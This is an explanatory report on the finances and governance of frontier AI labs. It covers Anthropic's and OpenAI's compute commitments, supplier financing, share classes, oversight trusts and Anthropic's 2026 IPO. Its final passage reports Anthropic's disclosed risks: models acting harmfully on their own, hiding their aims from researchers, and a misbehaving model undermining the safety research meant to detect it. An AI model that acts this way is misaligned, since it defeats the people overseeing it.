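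SpaceX's original contract may account for much of the $5 billion of short-term compute in Anthropic's third-quarter bill. Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct. This should improve its margins if demand holds up, but it would also commit Anthropic to years of rent in place of contracts it can soon cancel.

### OpenAI's shrinking total

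OpenAI has not published a filing like Anthropic's, so its obligations are harder to measure. In late 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, which was the value of the data-centre deals the company had announced, not all of them binding. Press reports in 2026 put OpenAI's planned spending on compute through 2030 at about $600 billion. Some of the difference comes from the shorter period, and spending under such plans also tends to rise over time, so the two totals do not show how much OpenAI has cut.

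A third figure is the total value of OpenAI's signed contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), based on the site's own tracker, puts it at $730.4 billion, counting capped contracts at their maximum value. This includes about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Most of the contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI could cancel its contracts more easily than Anthropic could.

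OpenAI's revenue is small compared with any of these totals. If the $600 billion covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $120 billion a year, about nine times the company's 2025 revenue. Smalera cites a report that OpenAI's operating margin was around minus 122% in the first quarter of 2026, meaning it spent about $2.22 for each dollar of revenue.

### How fast does Anthropic's revenue have to grow?

Anthropic's next amendment, on November 10, raised its total slightly to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives a rough schedule: $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027, a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. If payments are spread evenly within each period, Anthropic owes about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, then about $30 billion a year. The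 annual amount falls after 2030, probably because Anthropic has not yet signed most of its contracts for the 2030s.

Suppose Anthropic can afford to spend 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, slightly more than it did in the third quarter, leaving 40 cents for staff and everything else. It then needs revenue equal to its compute bill divided by 0.6. The table starts from annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion and applies three growth rates.

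| Year to September, $ billion | Commitments due | Revenue needed | No growth | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 71 | 118 | 68 | 82 | 102 |
| 2028 | 117 | 195 | 68 | 98 | 153 |
| 2029 | 117 | 195 | 68 | 118 | 230 |
| 2030 | 117 | 195 | 68 | 141 | 344 |

If its revenue did not grow, Anthropic could spend about $41 billion a year on compute. It would fall about $259 billion short over the four years, and its $146.6 billion in reserves would run out in the spring of 2029. With 20% annual growth, the shortfall would be about $160 billion, still more than its reserves. With 50% annual growth, it would need about $35 billion from its reserves in the first two years, after which revenue would more than cover the compute bills. Revenue would pay for all four years of compute if it grew by a little over 40% a year.

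That is slow by Anthropic's recent standards, since its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone. Sacra's estimate of an $80 billion run-rate for October is also almost as high as the first year's revenue in the 20% case. But a company growing quickly from a small base can slow sharply as it gets larger, and meeting these commitments will require several more years of growth.

The calculation counts every commitment as firm, which overstates the bills, because Anthropic could leave the SpaceX agreements and some suppliers may fail to deliver. But it excludes purchases without a fixed price and any compute Anthropic has yet to order, and Mowshowitz expects the company to need more compute. The calculation also excludes new money from investors, which could keep the company going through a few bad years.

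Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that a lab has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic therefore planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of possible outcomes. The company signed its contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX after that. If it still plans this way, it must either consider 40% annual growth a pessimistic forecast or expect to raise money to cover a shortfall.

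### Fixed bills in a slowdown

Two labs can have the same profit today and very different results in a slowdown. Suppose each has revenue of $100, spends $60 on compute and $30 on everything else, and earns $10. One has fixed compute contracts, while the other can adjust its compute spending in line with revenue.

| Change in revenue | Profit with fixed compute | Profit with adjustable compute |
|---|---|---|
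| Down 20% | −10 | 2 |
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Up 20% | 30 | 18 |

Fixed contracts increase both gains and losses. Anthropic has mostly seen the gains so far. Zinner notes that through mid-2026 its revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had already ordered. If sales stopped growing, the same contracts would hurt Anthropic more than the example suggests, because its bills are due to rise over the next few years. A pause in AI development could have a similar effect if it delayed new products while the bills continued.

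A lab in financial trouble could cut research staff or raise prices, though either might drive customers away. It could also try to renegotiate its computing contracts, and its suppliers might agree because a bankrupt customer could pay them even less. Alphabet and Meta have more freedom to postpone construction of their own data centres. They have also signed leases and equipment orders, but their advertising income could pay for them.

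### When the supplier provides the money

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a lab or lends to it, and the lab then buys from the supplier. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion the next month and offered up to $15 billion more.

Money from these agreements can pay for only part of what Anthropic has promised to spend. Google's full $30 billion is about a quarter of Anthropic's minimum spending with Google, and Amazon's $20 billion is less than a fifth of its minimum. Customers and other investors have to supply the rest. The investments cover a larger share at first, since the $10 billion that Google has already invested would cover more than half of an average year's minimum payment to Google.

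The clearest case is Anthropic's agreement to rent chips from Broadcom, worth up to $42 billion. Anthropic can pay the rent with notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt every quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. The rate rises to 13% for notes that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a breach period.

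Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers, and a chip company may understand an AI lab better than a bank does. Supplier financing can still mislead investors who treat a supplier's sales as evidence of independent demand. The money may also be unavailable when a lab needs it most. Google can delay some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon releases its money only as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded Google's targets, but a slowdown could reduce its revenue and funding at the same time.

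Outsiders cannot easily trace these connections. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but does not name it in the prospectus. Amazon's and Anthropic's stated values for the same notes also differ by $15.7 billion.

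### How losses could reach lenders

Suppliers often borrow to build what labs have ordered. In the spring of 2026, for example, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging a deal of about $36 billion. As Smalera describes it, a company set up for the purpose would borrow from investors, buy Google's chips, lease them to Anthropic and use the rent to repay the investors. Broadcom would give some protection on the safer notes in case the chips lost too much value. The debt was reportedly meant to stay off the balance sheet, which would make it harder for outsiders to see.

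If Anthropic stopped paying rent under such a deal, the investors would have to lease the chips to someone else or sell them. They would probably get a poor price if other labs were cutting back too, and they would bear any loss beyond Broadcom's protection. Some might then lend less to other data-centre projects, including those of healthy companies. A failing lab's supplier could lose its future sales, the value of its shares in the lab and any money it had lent, all at once.

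Some suppliers depend on the labs more than others. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment makes up about 19% of the $578 billion in unfilled orders at Amazon's cloud business. The roughly $300 billion that AIStockWire counts for Oracle comes entirely from OpenAI. Amazon also has a large retail business, so it could survive the loss of a lab more easily than Oracle could.

Financial authorities noticed the growth in borrowing well before the autumn. In March 2026, the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, found in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* that large technology companies were paying for a rising share of their investment with debt. In *All chips in!*, Bank of England staff similarly expected outside financing to become much more important as spending outgrew the companies' own cash.

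The Bank of England gave a stronger warning on November 26 in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). It estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank said the scale and breadth of this financing make the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks.

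The Bank also put the total potential exposure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX at just over $4 trillion, including existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). This is not a forecast of losses, and in ordinary times the companies could pay much of it from profits. Adding the labs' commitments to the total would count some obligations twice, because the cloud companies took them on to build capacity that the labs have promised to pay for. The Bank was also worried by the form of the financing, which it called "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If lenders don't know who would bear a loss, they may lend less to everyone.

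### The case that demand justifies the spending

Labs have so far had too little compute more often than too much. In early 2026, Anthropic limited how much its customers could use Claude because it lacked capacity. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it doubled some of the limits on its coding tool and removed restrictions at peak hours. Its operations also bring in cash, so it has not had to rely entirely on investors to pay for compute.

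The commitments also look moderate compared with the revenue investors expect. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify the $965 billion valuation it received in May. The calculation above requires only about $195 billion. At $345 billion, with 60 cents of each dollar going to compute, Anthropic would spend $207 billion a year on it, and its present contracts would be much too small. Investors who believe the valuation should therefore worry more about a shortage of compute than about unused capacity. But the valuation is also a forecast, and a slowdown that left Anthropic with unused compute would prove it wrong.

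Compute that one lab does not need may still be useful to another, as Colossus 1 was to Anthropic. If one lab lost its customers to a rival, the rival would probably need more chips, and suppliers could recover part of their losses. This would be much harder if demand for AI fell across the industry, or if more efficient models let every lab serve its customers with fewer chips.

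## Who owns the labs and what the owners want

Most of Anthropic's money came from investors who have almost no say in how the company operates. Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% when its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, all in non-voting stock. The seven co-founders together own 12.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026), but they control most shareholder votes. An owner's interest in a policy therefore affects a lab only if the owner can influence the lab, by voting or by some other means.

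### What each kind of owner gains

Venture funds gain from fast growth and a high price when they sell. Anthropic's IPO made fortunes for its founders, early employees and investors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). One fund, Sound Ventures, turned $435 million into a stake worth $7 billion. Such funds usually have to repay their own backers within about ten years. A disaster or lawsuit after they sell costs them nothing, unless the buyers foresee it and pay less.

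Cloud companies also gain when Anthropic's share price rises. Amazon and Google have put about $51 billion into Anthropic, and at the IPO price of $83 a share their stakes were worth about $308 billion. Amazon made some of its early investments through convertible notes, at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). It has converted only some of the notes, and converting the rest would raise its stake to 23.6%. These percentages count only existing shares. The $1.5 trillion valuation in press reports probably also counts shares that Anthropic has promised but not issued, since Amazon's $161 billion stake is only about 11% of it.

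A cloud company that invests in a lab also sells to it, unlike a venture fund. Suppose Anthropic spends an extra $100 on Amazon's computers and gets nothing useful for it. Amazon, which owns 14.6% of Anthropic, bears about $15 of the loss. If Amazon keeps 30 cents of each dollar of cloud sales as profit, it also earns $30, so it comes out about $15 ahead. A venture fund with the same stake would lose about $15. Amazon could therefore lose from a policy that reduced spending on compute, even if the policy made Anthropic more profitable.

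Cloud companies also compete with the labs they invest in. Google wants Anthropic to be valuable and to buy a lot of compute, but it also wants Gemini to win Anthropic's customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners can see its prices and terms on their platforms. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these investments when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

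Seven chip and cloud companies bought $26 billion of non-voting stock in Anthropic alongside its IPO. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, and Broadcom bought about $1 billion. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Broadcom is now Anthropic's supplier, potential lender and part-owner. Nvidia and the other chip makers sell to several labs, so they care less about which lab wins than about how much the labs spend in total.

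SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, borrowed to pay for part of its stake in OpenAI. An investor that borrows $10 billion at 8% owes $800 million a year in interest whether or not the shares rise, and a lab that reinvests everything it earns pays no dividends to cover it. Waiting for a return therefore costs SoftBank more than it costs an investor who used spare cash.

Employees who own shares have their jobs, their professional reputations and much of their wealth tied to one company. Anthropic's founders have far more at stake. Each has about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the IPO price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them, which would leave about $4 billion each. The pledge greatly reduces what a founder personally gains from a higher share price, but a higher price still means more money for the causes the founder supports.

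The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has a similar interest in the company's commercial success. It owns 26% of the business, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That stake would be worth about $325 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation in OpenAI's autumn fundraising. The Foundation has no shareholders, but how much it can spend on charity depends on how well OpenAI does.

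### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which separate votes from financial returns. The table uses the company's filing and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
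| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company that the co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep its board focused on the company's public purpose. The trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in Anthropic. The current trustees are Neil Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Anthropic says the trustees elect their own successors.

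Anthropic's trustees cannot themselves stop executives from releasing a model the trustees consider dangerous, because the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise the company and choose directors who might object. A majority of the board could then overrule or replace the chief executive. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on such a release.

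The Trust's four seats are a majority of the board only when all of them are filled. In October one was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the charter then in force normally let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The Trust's directors therefore could not outvote him by themselves until the Trust filled the empty seat.

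The founders have a further check on the Trust. For one designated seat of the Trust's four, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice and let employees decide, according to the Chinese site ifeng's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. It can do the same if the Trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The founders also control the election of the other three directors, so if employees sided with them over the designated seat, directors acceptable to the founders could hold four of the seven seats. This is probably what Mowshowitz means when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

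The founders have to act together to use their special share. If most of them cannot agree, its votes follow those of Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that, though he sees it as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing the whole board would be slow.

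Ordinary shareholders cannot overrule the founders while the special share exists. It is less clear whether investors could abolish the Trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a large majority of stockholders as a check on the trustees, with the required majority rising over time. The Trust's governing agreement was still not public in early October 2026, so loops could only presume that it contained such a power. If general votes are what count, any large majority now requires the founders' support.

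### OpenAI's Foundation and its investors

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors and less for later ones. If one of the first investors put in $10 million and the stake grew to $3 billion, the investor could keep $1 billion and the other $2 billion would go to the non-profit.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation that has ordinary shares and no cap. The investor in the example would now keep all $3 billion. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received its 26% stake and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation is better off under the new arrangement if OpenAI does moderately well, because it no longer waits for investors to reach their caps, but it would probably be worse off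 if OpenAI became worth hundreds of times what investors had paid.

Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, though later share sales have probably reduced its stake. It also kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Only the Foundation can appoint and remove OpenAI's directors, under an agreement with California's attorney general. Microsoft's influence comes mainly from its contracts and from OpenAI's need for its computers.

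At OpenAI, a group of staff assesses the risks of each new model, and Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The Foundation can also replace the company's directors, who can replace Altman.

On paper this gives the Foundation more power than Anthropic's Trust, which elects only four directors and cannot halt a release. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be checking their own decisions. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two members of the Foundation's board are more independent of the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, does not sit on the company's board, and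 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is only a non-voting observer on it.

### What directors can lawfully sacrifice

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors meet the duty to balance profit against other interests if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

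Suppose directors delay a model for six months because tests suggest it would help people carry out cyberattacks, and the delay costs $10 billion in sales. If they had considered both the tests and the cost, a court would probably accept their decision. But the law does not specify how much weight each interest deserves, so a court would probably also accept the decision of directors who looked at the same evidence and released the model.

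Directors of an ordinary company also have much of this freedom, since they can argue that preventing a disaster protects long-term profits. Benefit status matters most when they cannot make that argument. In a cash sale of the company, for example, an ordinary board would usually have to seek the best price, while a benefit corporation's board could accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer.

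Benefit status, which Ifeng's summary presents as protection against lawsuits from angry investors, makes such suits hard to win but does not prevent them. To enforce the duty to balance interests, stockholders must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's IPO price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. Amazon easily qualifies because the test counts shares, not votes.

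OpenAI is still private, and a 2% stake in it would be worth about $25 billion at its latest valuation, so few investors could sue alone. People harmed by a lab cannot sue under this law unless they own enough stock, though they may have claims under ordinary liability law. OpenAI also answers to state attorneys general, who supervise charities and negotiated conditions for its restructuring.

### When investors have pushed

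In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board had full legal authority over the company and used it to dismiss Altman. Investors pressed the board hard to bring him back. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Fortune (2026) reports, and many stood to lose money if a planned sale of their shares collapsed. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

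The episode is mixed evidence that financial interests override safety, though critics often cite it as proof. Fortune mentions reports that safety was part of the reason for the dismissal, but an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust instead. The staff may also have acted from loyalty to Altman. The episode does show that a board's legal powers have little effect if the employees can leave together and a rich company is ready to hire them.

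Investors had more direct influence over OpenAI's restructuring. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which it could reduce to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October. Investors got the profit cap removed without a vote because they could withhold money OpenAI wanted. But they did not get an earlier plan that would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants, with little control over the business. The final agreement with the attorneys general kept the Foundation in control, and Aprill considers it stronger than the earlier proposals.

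Shareholders can also punish a company by selling. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, which had an independent board that its parent company, Unilever, could not easily remove. After the board decided to stop sales in Israeli settlements, seven American states sold almost $1 billion of their pension funds' Unilever investments. The sales hurt Unilever more than they hurt the board, which is one reason investors may avoid companies with such boards.

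During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, outside investors had few formal ways to force the company to settle. Its preferred shareholders, mostly investors from earlier rounds, elected only one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. Earlier versions of the charter had given her more influence by requiring either her approval or the support of 61% of directors for certain matters, so four votes out of seven were not enough without her. Investors could still press executives in private or refuse to provide more money. The founders did not yet have the special share planned for them. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* later revealed the plan, citing sources who said the share would help insulate the founders from such outside pressure.

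### Can the structures survive the need for money?

Investors bought about $81 billion of shares in Anthropic's IPO knowing that the founders would control most votes, and suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares with no vote. Such terms have become common for technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, which Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Giving up votes has not usually cost investors money, although the strongest companies are probably the best able to demand such terms.

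Investors may be less patient if growth slows. Voting rules prevent shareholders from replacing a board, but investors can still refuse to provide more money. The $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from its November share sales would pay for about one year of its computing commitments at the rate due from late 2027. If revenue fell short and Anthropic needed more money, new investors could make their funding conditional on changes to the Trust or the share classes, as SoftBank did with OpenAI's structure. Several parties, including the Trust, would have to consent, but they might if the alternative was bankruptcy.

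A falling share price also puts pressure on a lab that pays its staff in shares, because it must issue more shares to offer the same pay. Researchers can still leave for a competitor even if the founders control the shareholder vote. Revenue and cash reserves may therefore protect Anthropic's independence as much as its charter does. OpenAI is in a weaker position because it needs outside money more.

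The structures also do not protect against the people they put in charge. Founders hold most of the votes at Meta and Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, so limiting shareholders' control is not unusual. Anthropic and OpenAI differ in that each has a separate body with a duty to a public purpose. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the Trust's independence. He calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

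As long as Anthropic can pay its bills, its founders and executives mostly choose its positions on public policy, since outside shareholders cannot dictate them. Pressure from Amazon or Google is therefore a weak explanation for what Anthropic asks of governments. The founders' own interests could still explain it, because they hold about $139 billion in shares and lead a company that has promised to spend several times that on compute.

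## Going public: prices, delays and new duties

A lab that needs more money than private investors will provide can turn to the stock market. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, a record according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). OpenAI, which needs outside money more than Anthropic does, has put off its listing until 2027. Going public also requires a company to disclose far more about itself and gives investors new grounds to sue, which can affect what its executives say about the dangers of AI.

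### From a private draft to the first trade

A company planning an American IPO usually starts by confidentially sending a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC staff comment on the draft, and the company revises it before competitors or customers can read it. Anthropic announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft, in a short notice citing Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering if it gives only a few facts. A company can still abandon an IPO at this stage without having published its accounts.

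To go ahead, it must publish the S-1 and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, as AllMind explains. In a roadshow, executives and banks present the shares to large investors and collect orders. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26 and waited the minimum 15 days. On November 10, Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

Demand was strong, and Anthropic raised both the number of shares and the price. The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, and that evening Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83. Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees for the shares it sold, compared with the roughly $59 billion it would have received at the middle of the original range. Existing shareholders sold the other 24 million shares for about $2 billion.

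Banks often sell about 15% more shares than the main offering includes and have 30 days to buy the extra shares they owe. If the price falls, they buy them in the market, which supports the price. If it rises, they buy them from the company at the offering price. Anthropic's banks had an option to buy 147 million extra shares, and EconoTimes reports that they had bought all of them by November 20. This brought Anthropic another $12 billion and meant that the banks no longer had to buy shares in the market when the price fell the following week.

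Anthropic took in about $118 billion before fees, including the $26 billion that chip and cloud companies paid for non-voting stock. Some reported totals are above $100 billion and others are $81 billion, probably because only some include the non-voting stock.

### A volatile first fortnight

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and fell close to $97 within half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). At the closing price of $97.17, investors in the main offering had a paper gain of almost $14 billion. Anthropic might have kept part of that money by charging more, but companies usually price an IPO somewhat low to make sure all the shares sell.

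The later prices in the table come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

| 2026 | Share price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | +17% |
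| November 20, close | $88.30 | +6% |
| Low of the following week | $73.85 | −11% |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| Close reported on December 3 | $119.68 | +44% |

Someone who bought at the opening and sold at the low would have lost a third of their money within days. The latest price in the table values Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion, using the same method that gave a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the IPO.

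Part of the early fall had little to do with Anthropic. Worries about AI had pushed the main American share indexes to seven-month lows on the day it listed (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The swings may also have been larger because only a small fraction of the company's shares was available to trade. The public bought about 1.1 billion shares, while the founders' and Amazon's holdings imply a total of about 13 billion.

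Employees and earlier investors own most of the remaining shares and have agreed not to sell them during a lock-up period, which often lasts about six months. In August, The Information reported in *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* that Anthropic was considering longer restrictions than usual. MarketWatch warns that billions of shares will become available over the next year and could depress the price. The German report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) predicts some new demand too, because Anthropic will soon join the Nasdaq-100 and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares.

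These swings matter for Anthropic's next share sale and for employees who hold much of their wealth in its stock, but they did not change the amount the company had already received. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned Amodei that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, so some of the gains and losses went to ordinary savers.

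### What a listed company can and must do

A listed company can raise more money much more easily than a private one, because its shares have a public price and investors already have its accounts. Alphabet, for example, sold $84.8 billion of shares in June. Employees of a listed company can eventually sell their shares on the market without waiting for the company to arrange a buyer. xAI gained these advantages through SpaceX, without attracting investors on its own.

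In return, the company normally has to report its results every quarter and announce important events promptly. If a lab delayed a model by four months for extra safety tests, it could explain the delay to a few large investors in confidence if it were private, but a listed lab would probably have to explain a fall in sales publicly. Its share price might drop before the tests were finished. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that critics worry this kind of pressure will bring Anthropic's commercial aims into conflict with its safety commitments.

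Many listed companies also risk a hostile takeover, in which a bidder buys shares from the public and then votes out the board. The bidder must disclose its stake once it owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. This kind of takeover cannot happen at Anthropic while the founders' special share carries 50.1% of general votes. Anthropic also describes itself as a "controlled company", a status that exempts a company from some Nasdaq rules, including the requirement that a majority of directors be independent.

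Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can sue. If an S-1 contains a material falsehood, or is misleading because of what it leaves out, people who bought shares in the offering can claim damages without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Directors and the banks that sold the shares may also have to pay, unless they can show they checked the document with reasonable care.

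If Anthropic had left a serious safety failure out of its S-1, and its shares fell from $83 to $53 when the failure became public, buyers could claim up to $30 a share. The total could reach about $34 billion for the 1.127 billion shares the public bought. A court would subtract any part of the fall that had another cause. Claims over later statements, such as a chief executive's interview, are harder to win, because investors must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

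### Why has OpenAI not listed?

OpenAI filed its own confidential draft in June 2026. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the company might wait until 2027 to list (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. SoftBank's shareholders had expected OpenAI to list soon, and SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% in a day.

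Altman gave a different reason on September 11, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. He said the company first had work to do on safety and alignment, including with governments and the rest of the industry. In *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, Estrada (2026) calls his statement the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026. That same week, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic over safety, and his warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade had set off calls for a slowdown.

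Some investors had meanwhile cut their commitments to OpenAI's autumn funding round during a sell-off in AI shares, and by the end of October the company had lowered its target from $30 billion to about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). A month later the round was still open. Backers had doubts about the price (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*). One financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that none of their wealthy clients wanted to invest and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

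Safety seems unlikely to have been the original reason for the delay, because the June reports came more than two months before Altman's interview. It could have become a reason later, since the public was alarmed in September and executives preparing an IPO have to spend much of their time on investors. But Anthropic faced the same alarm and went ahead, and it is hard to see why November was a good time for a frontier lab to list if September was too soon for any of them.

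The financial explanation also has gaps. OpenAI's reduced valuation of $1.25 trillion is still above the $1 trillion that Altman reportedly wanted, so that target alone can't explain why the company kept waiting. Public investors might have valued OpenAI lower than private investors did, especially once they could compare its losses with Anthropic's results. The weak funding round can't explain the September statement either, unless Altman already knew that demand was poor. As late as November, he told Semafor that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

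Price or market conditions therefore seem to explain the first delay better than safety does, though safety may have contributed to the decision to rule out 2026. Altman also had reason to prefer the safety explanation in public, because it made OpenAI look responsible, whereas admitting that investors would not pay enough could have hurt the funding round. OpenAI plans to list in the first half of 2027. If it lists soon after AI shares recover, while the safety problems Altman described remain unsolved, the financial explanation will look stronger.

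Waiting has a downside for OpenAI, which had secured about $11 billion by early December, enough for less than three months of the compute spending it planned for 2026. Anthropic raised more than ten times as much in November. Faisal says investors were also wary because Anthropic's IPO valued it at $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion they had first expected. Anthropic's shares have since risen by more than enough to make up the difference, which may make OpenAI easier to sell to investors.

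### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe

Anthropic's S-1 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, the section that lists what could hurt an investment. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that SpaceX's section took up 38 of more than 250 pages. Mills counts about 69,800 words in Anthropic's section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public.

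The section says that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or let them act with little supervision. It adds that some people inside Anthropic share this concern. It also warns that models might act harmfully on their own and are getting better at hiding their aims from researchers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) explains that because Claude now does much of Anthropic's safety research, a badly behaved model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

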